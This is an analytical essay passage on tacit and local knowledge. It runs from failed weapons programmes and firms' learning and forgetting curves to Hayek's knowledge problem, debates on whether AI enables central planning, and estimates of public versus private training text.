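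Lack of money or trained scientists cannot easily explain disappointing results in the Soviet case. Ouagrham-Gormley looks instead at how programmes organised and managed their work, and at whether people in one part could learn from people in another. Secrecy makes such learning harder. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, so it had to hide its work, and clandestine programmes restrict the contacts through which practical knowledge spreads. In her account, organisation matters as well as hands-on skill, because a team can't learn from an expert who isn't allowed to talk to it. But results that disappointed a superpower's planners could still have been very dangerous, so "rarely achieved the expected results" is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

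Aum Shinrikyo had about $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members once sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but harmed nobody. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera attributes the failure to a series of mistakes that the cult's specialists did not catch because none of them had experience of those particular tasks. A reader who said they had worked with DNA objected in a comment on the essay that Aum was freakishly incompetent and that much ordinary laboratory work needs no expert touch. The reader added that the Rajneeshee cult's less ambitious attack in Oregon in 1984 had been relatively successful. Aum's failure alone does not show whether another group with the same resources would fail.

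The more general reply is that technology removes the need for the skill. Companies sell kits for tasks that once took months to learn, laboratories order custom DNA from suppliers, and robots handle liquids more steadily than students do. In George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with her, Ouagrham-Gormley answers that new tools, including AI, demand new expertise to solve the problems they create. Iraq's experience with its imported machines supports her view. Olvera likewise reports that automated laboratories work well on procedures experts have calibrated them for, but need calibrating again for each new one.

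This answer is only partly convincing. A tool can require new skills and still lower the total skill needed, if the new skills are more common or come with the purchase. Los Alamos once had a roomful of people doing its calculations on mechanical calculators, and any later programme could replace them with a computer and someone trained to use it. Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. For now, she sees gaps between the automated steps, some of which no legitimate supplier would fill. Trials with novices can test whether AI advice can already stand in for a mentor.

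### Delay, cost and failure

For states with large organisations, it is much clearer that missing know-how increased the effort and time needed to build a nuclear weapon than that it stopped them from building one. Britain's first plan for its atomic research establishment, which covered reactors as well as weapons, called for fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The delays ran to years, but the American monopoly lasted only four years, and an unknown part of that time was spent producing plutonium. A four-year lead might matter enormously in a fast-moving contest, but this one did not let the United States dominate the world.

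The outright failures came where people could not easily recruit experienced colleagues or learn from them openly. Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo both had money and documents. Lack of skill is not the only possible explanation in either case, and an intelligence analyst would want to check several others first. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article for the CIA's journal, begins by listing what a state needs, besides the will, to build nuclear weapons, including fissile material, money, several kinds of specialist, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A programme that lacks any of these will also tend to look as if it lacks know-how.

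The record is also a biased sample. Governments hide successful programmes. Israel has never acknowledged its nuclear arsenal, and South Africa built a bomb with a relatively small covert effort but admitted it only in 1993, after giving it up. Failed programmes are easier to study because inspectors and courts get access to the people and papers. Investigators who know that a group failed can always find something its members did not know, but nobody lists the gaps in knowledge of groups that succeeded anyway. This probably makes missing skill look more decisive than it was. There may be some bias in the other direction, since a government that found the work too hard and quietly stopped after a year would leave historians little evidence.

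## What do firms know that their documents do not record?

It is easier to measure how much firms know beyond their drawings and manuals, and how quickly they lose it, than to do the same for nuclear weapons programs. Few states have built nuclear weapons, and they hide most of the work, while firms make the same product repeatedly and often record the hours it takes.

### Routines

In 1982, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter based a theory of the firm on this sort of knowledge. They started with individuals, in a chapter called *Skills*, because they thought an organisation's behaviour could, in a limited but important sense, be reduced to that of its members. They then argued that firms have a counterpart to skills, which they called routines. A routine is a regular way for several people to get something done, such as filling an order or setting up a machine for a new job.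 According to AcaWiki's summary of their book, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, routines also serve as the firm's memory, although the knowledge ultimately resides in individuals.

Suppose a customer orders a spare part. The sales clerk knows which customers call everything urgent. The planner knows which machine can take a small job without disrupting the week's schedule, and the machinist knows how that machine drifts when it is cold. Each needs to know only their own step and the signal that starts it, perhaps a form or a phone call. The firm delivers the part, but nobody there could write instructions that would let a stranger do the whole job. A manager could draw a flowchart of the steps but would lack the skill each one requires.

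Someone could still collect this knowledge by interviewing all three people or reading their messages, but would probably miss the reasons for some of what they do. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organisations as turning the lessons of past experience into routines. Newcomers can then follow a routine without knowing what problem led someone to adopt it years earlier.

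The anthropologist Julian Orr watched people work around the limits of their firm's documents. According to Works in Progress, by 1984 he was studying the technicians who repaired Xerox's copiers. Their documentation linked error codes to faults and repairs. *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (Brown and Duguid, 1991) retells a case in which a copier kept crashing and produced plenty of error codes, but the codes did not match the crashes. Neither the technician nor the specialist he called in could explain it. While they tested the machine, they told each other about earlier machines with some of the same symptoms. The stories gave them ideas for new tests, and the results reminded them of more stories. Eventually they found that both had met the same problem before, in rather different forms, and this led them to the diagnosis.

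Brown and Duguid conclude that people's actual work usually differs fundamentally from how manuals, training programmes and job descriptions present it. A model trained on those documents would learn the official version. However, the technicians diagnosed the copier's fault by talking, so a recording of their conversation could have captured much of what the manual lacked. We also can't tell from one baffling fault how often the error codes were right.

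### Learning and forgetting curves

In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that aircraft became cheaper to build as a manufacturer built more of them. His figures led to the "20 per cent learning curve", in which the cost of an aircraft falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles. If the first aircraft takes 100 units of labour, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.2. The formula is *L* = *A* × *n*ᵇ, where *L* is the labour for the *n*th aircraft, *A* is the labour for the first, and *b* is about −0.32, because 2ᵇ must equal 0.8. Reducing labour by another fifth takes eight more aircraft, and the next reduction takes sixteen more.

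The formula does not show where the knowledge is. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Lanier Benkard distinguishes industries such as semiconductors, where engineers keep making small adjustments to the process, from aircraft and shipbuilding, where workers mainly improve by repeating their tasks. An engineer can write down a new temperature setting more easily than a fitter can write down the skill gained from working on forty fuselages.

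In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple proposed a model in which costs can rise again, unlike on Wright's curve, because experience fades. Each month's experience equals the previous month's experience multiplied by a retention rate, δ, plus the previous month's output. If δ is 1, the firm forgets nothing. They applied the model to American shipyards in the Second World War and concluded that the yards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge a month, according to a passage by César Hidalgo that the blogger kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would have 3 to 14 per cent of its knowledge left after a year.

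Later work casts serious doubt on that estimate. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) uses data rebuilt from primary sources in the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will probably need more hours even if its workers have forgotten nothing. Thompson found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as 3 to 6 per cent a month. At those rates, a yard would still have roughly half to 70 per cent of its knowledge after a year.

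Benkard had better data, because Lockheed gave him the labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. Output varied from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. The hours per aircraft fell steeply until number 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose to a second peak with number 181 in March 1980. The ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well but fails on the full set.

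Benkard tried several other explanations. A strike in 1977 came when Lockheed was building very few aircraft anyway. Keeping idle workers on the books would have raised hours per aircraft most when output was lowest, but hours peaked when output was high. Letting experience fade cut the model's squared error by more than three-quarters. When Benkard also allowed for the introduction of a new version of the aircraft, he estimated that the firm retained 96 per cent of its experience from one month to the next (δ = 0.96), which means that about 39 per cent disappears in a year (0.96¹² ≈ 0.61). At his learning rates of 35 to 40 per cent, a year without production would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by roughly 40 per cent. At a steady two aircraft a month, experience would level off at about fifty aircraft's worth (2 ÷ 0.04), however many Lockheed had built.

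Lost drawings are an unlikely explanation, since Lockheed kept production going and changed the process little. Benkard thinks the movement of workers matters more. After layoffs the firm often could not rehire the same people. Its union contract also let senior workers displace junior colleagues during layoffs and gave them rights to better jobs that became available, so a single opening could move as many as ten people. The firm could become worse at building aircraft even if its workers remembered everything about their old jobs. Benkard could not measure these effects directly. He inferred experience from output alone, so his estimate combines individual forgetting, people leaving and people changing jobs.

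Much of the experience was also specific to one version of the aircraft. The new version of the L-1011 had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Lockheed built it in the same plants, but Benkard estimated that only about 70 per cent of the production tasks were the same as for the earlier version.

These curves are evidence that inexperience increases the labour needed for production, but only weak evidence that it makes production impossible. Lockheed could build the first L-1011 with no experience of building one, though it took six times the labour. An AI system in charge of a new factory might also need extra labour at first, because some of the knowledge it needed would not exist until the factory had made something. But a firm can copy and store a model, so once a system had learned the work, the firm would not lose that knowledge through retirements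 or a union's seniority rules.

### Why good practice is hard to copy

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, calls information "sticky" when it is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. In *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, he treats tacit information as one kind of sticky information. A clearly written archive can also be sticky if a newcomer has to read a million pages to find the one they need.

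*"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) argues that when all the sticky, or hard-to-move, information a problem needs is at one site, people tend to solve the problem there. When a customer knows how a machine will be used and its manufacturer knows how to build it, the work may go back and forth between them as the manufacturer builds prototypes and the customer reports problems. If this costs too much, they can divide the problem so that each part needs information from only one site, or pay to make the information easier to move. An AI system that can do the reasoning anywhere still needs the customer's information, which is one reason missing company context can limit such systems at work.

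Gabriel Szulanski (1996) reports that gaps of 200 to 300 per cent are typical when companies compare their own units, even though copying a practice between sites with the same owner and no patent barriers should be relatively easy. He studied 122 transfers of best practice in eight companies, with 271 observations in all. He used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combination of possible causes that best matches a weighted combination of measures of difficulty.

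Szulanski found that when a practice fails to spread between sites, problems with knowledge matter more than the poor motivation managers usually blame, such as one plant hoarding its methods or another resenting being told what to do. The recipients may not already know enough to recognise and use what they are offered (low absorptive capacity), or nobody may be sure why the practice works (causal ambiguity). The two sites may also have a difficult relationship, which matters if the recipients have to keep coming back with questions. The laser builders had met all three problems in the 1970s. Szulanski's analysis shows only correlations, though, and participants may find it easier to report that a practice was confusing than that they did not want it.

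Even when a transferred practice works at first, people may later abandon it and go back to what they did before. According to Knowledge at Wharton's description of Szulanski's account, this can happen when difficulties arise in the final stage of a transfer, as people start to treat the practice as normal. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski found that adapting a practice to the new site made transfers across borders harder. If nobody knows which details matter, a change intended to help may remove an important one. The causation might also run the other way, with people making more changes to practices that were already causing trouble.

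Darr, Argote and Epple, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania every week for a year and a half. The stores were all franchises of one corporation but had ten different owners. Costs fell with experience, and what a store learned helped other stores with the same owner but not those with different owners. Making pizza is not hard to describe, so the more likely reason is that people at stores with the same owner meet and telephone each other, and have less reason to keep a useful trick to themselves.

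### Did writing it down simply not pay?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argue that economists had become too impressed by tacit knowledge. They think most knowledge called tacit is merely unwritten, because nobody expected writing it down to be worth the cost. They consider knowledge that can never be put into words of little interest to economics, since no change in costs would affect it.

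According to Cowan and colleagues, recording knowledge costs the most at the start, because people first need a shared vocabulary and a model of the subject, which together make up a "codebook". After that, each further message costs little to write and almost nothing to copy. Recording knowledge is therefore worthwhile when many people in different places will use it and it will stay correct for a long time. It may not be worthwhile for a procedure that three people use and change every month.

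Cowan and colleagues also argue that observers often see tacit knowledge where there is none. Members of a skilled group may know their codebook so well that they never open it. A visitor who sees them working without documents will conclude that their knowledge is tacit, although there is a text that newcomers could study.

If they are right, making recording easier should turn a good deal of tacit knowledge into codified knowledge. Suppose a technician takes an hour to write up an unusual repair, and a colleague who reads the note saves ten minutes. The note saves time overall only if the fault recurs more than six times. If an AI system transcribes the conversation beside the copier and drafts the note, and the technician spends five minutes checking it, one recurrence is enough. AI can also save the reader time by finding the relevant note among thousands. It may even reduce the need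 for a codebook, if a language model can recognise that two technicians have described the same fault in different words. Most such notes would be closed records, so they would help a firm's own AI system more than a model trained on public text.

Other economists see a larger difference between knowledge and codified information. Arena and colleagues, in their *Introduction* (2012) to the economics of knowledge, trace one objection back to Polanyi's account of skill. A transcript of the conversation would miss what the technician felt when turning the rollers by hand, and any habit that neither person had noticed. A codebook also needs a reader who can apply it. Szulanski's evidence on absorptive capacity suggests that many recipients can't apply what they are given, even when the source is available to answer questions, though a model trained on a wide range of text may be better prepared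 than a new employee.

Keith Pavitt reviewed research on the subject since Nelson and Winter's book and thought it had progressed most where empirical evidence enriched their ideas and least where discussion stayed mainly theoretical. His warning applies to this dispute. Studies of forgetting measure costs or hours of labour, so they cannot show how much of the lost experience a better manual would have saved.

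An employee who is hard to replace because of what she knows has a reason to keep it to herself, even if it would be easy to record. Whether local knowledge gets recorded therefore depends on who owns it as well as how hard it is to write down. Firms also have to keep recording as production changes. If an aircraft manufacturer wrote down everything its workers knew about one model, then introduced another whose production tasks overlapped with the first as much as Benkard estimated, nearly a third of the tasks would be new, and workers would not yet have any experience of them to record.

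## Why did Hayek think local knowledge could not be centralised, and does AI change that?

Workers' knowledge of their jobs goes out of date when a firm changes what it makes. Friedrich Hayek thought something similar happens across a whole economy every day, and that this was why no central authority could run one well. His argument contributed to a dispute about socialism that had begun 25 years earlier.

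### The calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not allocate its resources efficiently. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one can ask engineers how many tonnes of each material she would need, but without prices she can't tell which bridge would use up less of what people want for other purposes. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) quotes Mises as writing that not even the greatest genius could compare all the possible methods of production without an aid to calculation such as prices.

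Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s and early 1940s that a planning board could set prices itself. Lange proposed doing this by trial and error, as *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) explains. If the board prices copper at 100 and factories order 1,200 tonnes when the mines supply only 1,000, it raises the price to 110 and compares orders with supply again. If copper piles up unsold, the board lowers the price.

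According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Lange came to see the market as a pre-electronic computing device, and claimed that a computer could solve the same equations in under half a second. If the difficulty of central planning lies in solving equations, better computers should eventually settle the debate in the planners' favour.

### Hayek's argument

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody ever has all the knowledge needed to find the best economic plan, because it exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people. He accepted that someone who did know everyone's preferences, all the available resources and every way of using them could find that plan by logic alone.

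Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A well-chosen group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but they would not know about a half-idle machine or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper can make a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Only a few people notice such facts, which may be true for only a few days. Most of these examples are of local rather than tacit knowledge.

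Hayek then argued that economic problems arise only because things change. If a planner could fix a detailed plan for years and keep to it, the job would be much easier. In practice, managers struggle constantly to keep costs down, and goods keep flowing because one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. National statistics show little of this because totals change much less than the details. Officials also have to lump together things that differ in location and quality to compile them. A table may show 10,000 tonnes of coal in a region without showing that a third of it is behind a washed-out bridge.

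Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions. This person doesn't know what is happening elsewhere, but Hayek thought prices solved that problem. Suppose a new use for tin appears, or a source of tin disappears. The price rises, and a firm that makes cans uses less tin without needing to know which happened. Some firms switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too. Tens of thousands of people economise on tin, though perhaps only a handful know why.

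Hayek made two qualifications that matter for AI. He thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could have reached the same result as the market, so he was not claiming that central planning is logically impossible. He also wrote that local knowledge is useful only if decisions are left to the person who has it "or are made with his active coöperation". This seems to leave room for a central system that asks people what they know, provided they answer honestly and in time.

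### Three different obstacles

Economists have read at least three different obstacles into this argument, and AI does not affect them equally.

The simplest objection to central planning is that a planner would have too much to compute. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) examines socialist planning in terms of computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. A planner choosing how much of each of 80,000 goods to give each of six billion people would have to set 4.8 × 10¹⁴ quantities. With a method whose work grows with the cube of that number, a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 10¹⁸ years. A planner could instead use faster methods, or set only the totals and let people choose for themselves. This obstacle shrinks as computers and methods improve.

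A planner might instead be unable to get the data. This is closest to what Hayek wrote in 1945, but part of his case is weaker now. Officials used to work from statistical summaries because they could not handle the details, whereas a shop's computer can now send headquarters the item, place and minute of every sale. Still, perhaps nobody has measured the relevant fact, the person who knows it may prefer to keep it quiet, or it may be out of date when it arrives.

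*Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) summarises a stronger view held by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argues that AI planners could never collect enough data to predict accurately, especially in complex systems whose parts influence one another. One of his examples is that AI cannot predict a coin toss, but neither can the person holding the coin. An argument for local decisions has to rest on cases in which someone on the spot knows more than a central planner could find out.

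The last possibility is that some of the data do not exist until people choose. The economist Lynne Kiesling gives an example in Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*. You probably couldn't say now what you would pay for a can of sparkling water, but you would find out at an airport where you could either buy one for $1.99 or fill a bottle at the fountain for free. Kiesling thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu misread Hayek's argument as one about computing power. She acknowledges, though, that Hayek only began to point towards this kind of knowledge in 1945 and developed the idea in the 1960s. He later compared competition to a sporting event, which would be pointless if everyone knew the winner in advance.

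No sensor can record a preference that nobody has formed yet, but it may be possible to predict one. Davidson, who doubts that AI can solve Hayek's problem, accepts that an AI system could forecast demand for cold drinks from the weather and past sales. Prediction is harder for a product nobody has sold before. Simulations of planning have not yet settled how much this difficulty matters. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, for instance, gives its simulated planner a noisy signal of demand but does not model the discovery of new knowledge.

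### A headquarters and its managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by making local knowledge easier to transfer and by letting a central decision-maker process more of it. Their mathematical model has two local managers and a headquarters. In one of their examples, a café chain, each café is a physical asset paired with an information asset, such as knowledge of what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. In the model, a café is worth nothing to anyone who lacks the knowledge that goes with it.

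The café managers and headquarters all put in effort that no contract can fully specify, then divide the proceeds. Each gets a share (its Shapley value) that depends on how much it would add to the groups that could form. A manager who owns her café could run it alone if negotiations with headquarters failed. This strengthens her bargaining position, so she has more reason to spend time learning about the neighbourhood. Ownership of the cafés therefore affects how hard everyone works and how much they produce in total.

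The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable a little extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort, between 0 and 1, that she could still obtain without headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig first leave out the problem of local knowledge. They show that central ownership produces more in total if

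λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from the bargaining. What a manager could produce with headquarters but without the other manager counts for one-sixth of her incentive, and what she could produce alone counts for half. Central ownership multiplies the first part by λ but removes the second, so it gives her a stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6.

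The second result assumes that some local knowledge cannot be transferred, and in that case local ownership produces more. Suppose headquarters owns both cafés and bargains with the first manager alone. It gets nothing from the second café, because it lacks the second manager's knowledge. The comparison between central and local ownership therefore no longer includes a gain from coordination. The only remaining difference is that a manager who owns her café can run it herself if bargaining fails.

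The third result supposes that knowledge can be transferred but that headquarters can process only some of it. With N units, of which headquarters can process K, central ownership produces more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are ten units, the coordination gain is 2 and local autonomy is 0.2. If headquarters can process five units, the threshold is about 2.49 and the condition fails. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24 and the condition holds easily, though processing seven would be enough.

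The conditions for central ownership are sufficient but not necessary. A coordination gain of 2 falls short of the 2.49 threshold, but central ownership could still be better if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough to outweigh the loss. The example also makes the harsh assumption that when headquarters owns a café but can't process its information, its two-party bargain with the café's manager contributes nothing to anyone's incentives. If headquarters could instead let such cafés run as they would have without coordination, the same reasoning would give a threshold of about 1.49 with five units. A gain of 2 would then already make central ownership better, so the extra processing power from AI would change less than the original formula suggests.

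A larger limitation is that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume AI makes local knowledge transferable. They use their model to work out what would follow, and support the assumption separately with examples such as digitised archives and systems that learn from expert workers' records. They also treat local knowledge as an asset that headquarters can take over once, whereas Hayek's shipper needs to learn something new every week. Finally, the model has no market prices, which were Hayek's answer to the coordination problem.

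Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote Hayek on leaving decisions to the person with the knowledge, but omit his alternative, which is to make them with that person's active cooperation. The alternative describes many firms quite well, since headquarters often decides after asking the people on the spot.

### Cookies and supermarkets

Some companies moved local decisions to headquarters before modern AI. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain had a computer system that used forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said co-founder Debbi Fields. Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, so managers there could see sales of each product as they happened. By 1991 it had a system that generated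 restocking orders for each store. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that central managers decided exactly what each store would stock and how much.

These cases are good evidence against the idea that knowledge of time and place can never reach a centre. Surplus stock in one store, which is close to one of Hayek's own examples, would have been visible at Walmart's headquarters. The cases are weaker evidence that headquarters learned everything the local managers knew, because a cookie shop that sells the same few products everywhere may have less use for local knowledge. The chain might have lost some sales that an alert manager would have made, but gained more from consistency and lower costs.

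Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growth of large firms. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Other research links investment in information technology to larger firms and more concentrated industries. But market shares do not show who makes decisions inside a firm, and large retailers have other advantages, such as greater bargaining power over suppliers.

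Getting local information can also take deliberate effort. General Motors tried to centralise information at its headquarters in the 1920s, but a downturn in 1924 revealed that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, set up dealer reports and hired an outside firm to supply data on new registrations. Davidson uses this to argue that planning within a firm depends on information from the market outside. The episode also suggests that a headquarters may be able to buy information that it realises it lacks.

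Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. People are still better at some tasks that depend on being present, such as reading a face, and at rare cases with little data. Even if AI made every decision, some of it would have to act locally. A rover on Mars, for example, can't wait minutes for instructions from Earth. Laws may require a human decision or prevent companies from pooling data, and people may want a human judge even if a machine would do as well. They add that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods. This is an important concession because Hayek thought constant change was the normal condition of an economy. Still, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of economic activity as AI improves.

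### Which way would the knowledge move?

The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also move power away from headquarters. Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters has much tacit knowledge of its own, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions are already written down in the franchise manual. With AI, the owner of one restaurant might be able to forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does, and so have less need to belong to one.

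He gives two further reasons to expect this. AI may let one person do work that once took several departments, and it has been spreading quickly, with 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 using generative AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move away from the centre, but think centralisation would still have the advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of one organisation can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism, though he leaves that to others to answer.

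Goldfarb's reply offers little support for the view that missing knowledge will limit AI. He disagrees with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig about who will benefit when tacit knowledge becomes easier to transfer, but his first argument depends on AI being able to transfer it.

In the July 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the AI company Thinking Machines defends a position closer to Hayek's original one. The company argues that intelligence alone is enough only in fields where the goal is fixed and can be stated, and where no relevant knowledge is hidden. Chess and mathematics meet both conditions. A chess player wants to win and can see the whole board, whereas a shopkeeper has several changing goals and relies on know-how that she keeps revising as customers react. The company concludes that collecting such knowledge for one central AI would fail for the same reasons as central planning,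 so AI should be distributed among the people who have the knowledge.

The two conditions help identify work that an AI system can do without learning more about the world. But AI can sometimes succeed even when information is hidden. Computer programs have beaten professional poker players without seeing their cards, by working out the probabilities. A poker program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules, which a shopkeeper cannot do with her customers.

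Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to emphasise local knowledge. It sells models that customers can fine-tune on company data, and it acknowledges in its essay that it benefits when customers use their unique advantages. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper also has an industry connection, since slides by Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) list OpenAI as one of Hitzig's affiliations. Neither fact makes the arguments wrong, but Thinking Machines' product suggests a limit to the company's own argument. If customers can put their local knowledge into a model, that knowledge can be transferred to some extent, and the remaining dispute is about who controls the copy and how often someone has to update it.

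On the blog Cafe Hayek, DBx (2026) quoted a newspaper report on the essay and added that AI could no more replace markets than an abacus could. The comparison is unfair if the problem is getting data to the centre, because an abacus can't record sales or read a manager's report. The comparison is more reasonable if the missing knowledge doesn't exist yet.

### Knowledge that comes from trying

Economists in the Austrian tradition of Mises and Hayek emphasise this last problem most. Cosmos Institute, replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, argues that markets create knowledge as well as transmitting it. When an entrepreneur launches a product, its success or failure shows everyone whether customers will buy it at its price. Nobody knew this before the launch, so no algorithm could have found it by collecting what people already knew.

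The essay's best example is the Sony Walkman. Sony co-founder Akio Morita had noticed that people took large stereos to the beach and listened to music in their cars. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Cosmos Institute argues that more survey data would not have helped, because the Walkman's existence was part of why people wanted one.

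The economist Israel Kirzner describes a mother who buys her crying child a five-dollar toy, then realises that it is just marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. Kirzner used the story to distinguish having information from being alert enough to act on it. But the story seems to favour AI, because a system with information about the child and the marbles could combine it to suggest the homemade version. A system with very broad information may make many connections that people overlook.

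Davidson argues that AI cannot do an entrepreneur's job because it learns from data about the past, while entrepreneurs look forward. He cites a 2023 finding that language models could not generalise beyond their training data, which is now much too pessimistic as a general claim. Even Thinking Machines, which wants to keep people involved, writes that the leading models are solving long-standing mathematical problems on their own. Entrepreneurs, too, have only the past to learn from until they try something.

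Someone had to sell the Walkman to find out whether people wanted it, but the example doesn't show that the seller had to be a person. An AI system could notice the stereos on the beach, propose a smaller player, pay a factory to make a thousand and see how many sold. Like its human competitors, it would have to wait for customers to respond and would lose money on some of its guesses. The argument that people's choices create knowledge is therefore a strong objection to a planner who hopes to replace trials with calculation, but a weaker one to an AI system that can run trials itself.

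A reader who commented on the Cosmos Institute essay agreed that society would not end up with a totally planned economy, but thought it could still become dramatically more centralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, all of which could happen while markets still exist.

A company run by AI could also use prices as Hayek said people do, to benefit from knowledge it doesn't have. If it needed tin, it could pay the market price without knowing anything about the mines, and the miners would use their local knowledge to produce the tin. Hayek's argument is therefore a much greater problem for an AI system that tried to abolish markets than for one that traded in them.

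There may still be a limit to how far such a company could grow. Davidson describes an argument by Murray Rothbard, another economist in the Austrian tradition, that a firm can judge whether each stage of its production is worthwhile only if someone outside the firm trades the same goods. If the company bought every tin mine and every firm that used tin, nobody else would trade the metal, so the company would have no outside price to use in deciding whether its tin should go into cans or solder. It would have to work that out itself, much as Lange's planning board would have had to.

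## How much recorded information lies outside public training text, and can AI developers get it?

Firms, hospitals and governments keep many written records that they never publish. Unlike Checkhov's skill with a clamp or a preference that a shopper has not yet formed, these records are already in a form that a language model can read. How much the lack of them limits AI depends on what they contain and what developers must do to get them.

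### Why people keep records closed

A company keeps a manufacturing process secret so that rivals can't copy it. A patent would require it to publish the invention, and its monopoly would eventually expire. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but the law protects it only against theft and breach of confidence, so a rival that works out the same process independently may use it. Someone who obtained a chipmaker's process settings could save years of trial and error if they also had the machines and people to use them.

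Most company files are routine records such as emails, fault reports, price lists and abandoned designs. Companies keep these private because they contain information about customers and staff, and because the company gains nothing by publishing them. They interest AI developers mainly because they show work in progress. For example, the messages behind a finished report show what the client asked for, which draft the manager rejected, and why.

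Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, partly because journals and employers reward successes. A drug company that has tested ten thousand compounds can train a model on all its failures, but an outsider reading the journals will mostly see the few compounds that worked.

Doctors and banks have a legal duty to protect the records of their patients and customers. A researcher could use millions of medical records to learn which treatments suit which patients, and a hostile government might be able to use a politician's records to blackmail him. Private messages could serve the same purposes, and they also reveal who trusts whom. Governments classify documents to protect weapon designs, military plans and informants. Such documents have the most obvious strategic value, though officials may also classify a dull report because its contents would reveal who supplied them.

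### The stock of public text

The best-known estimate of how much public text exists comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that Google has indexed about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, these central figures give 250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion and a 95 per cent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

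Many of these pages are duplicates or junk. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of the text left after removing duplicates, but can train on that portion several times. The two adjustments roughly offset each other, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, training sets would reach the limit around 2028, though the estimate ranges from 2026 to 2032. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, a 2025 paper, repeats the 400 trillion and 2028 estimates.

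Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed content platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold around a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), and that messaging services such as WhatsApp hold about as many. Together, these are several times their central estimate for the indexed web, yet they calculate that using all of this text would delay a shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, because training sets grow so quickly. They also doubt that developers could use it all, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy, the writing is probably worse than on the open web, and competing companies control different parts of it.

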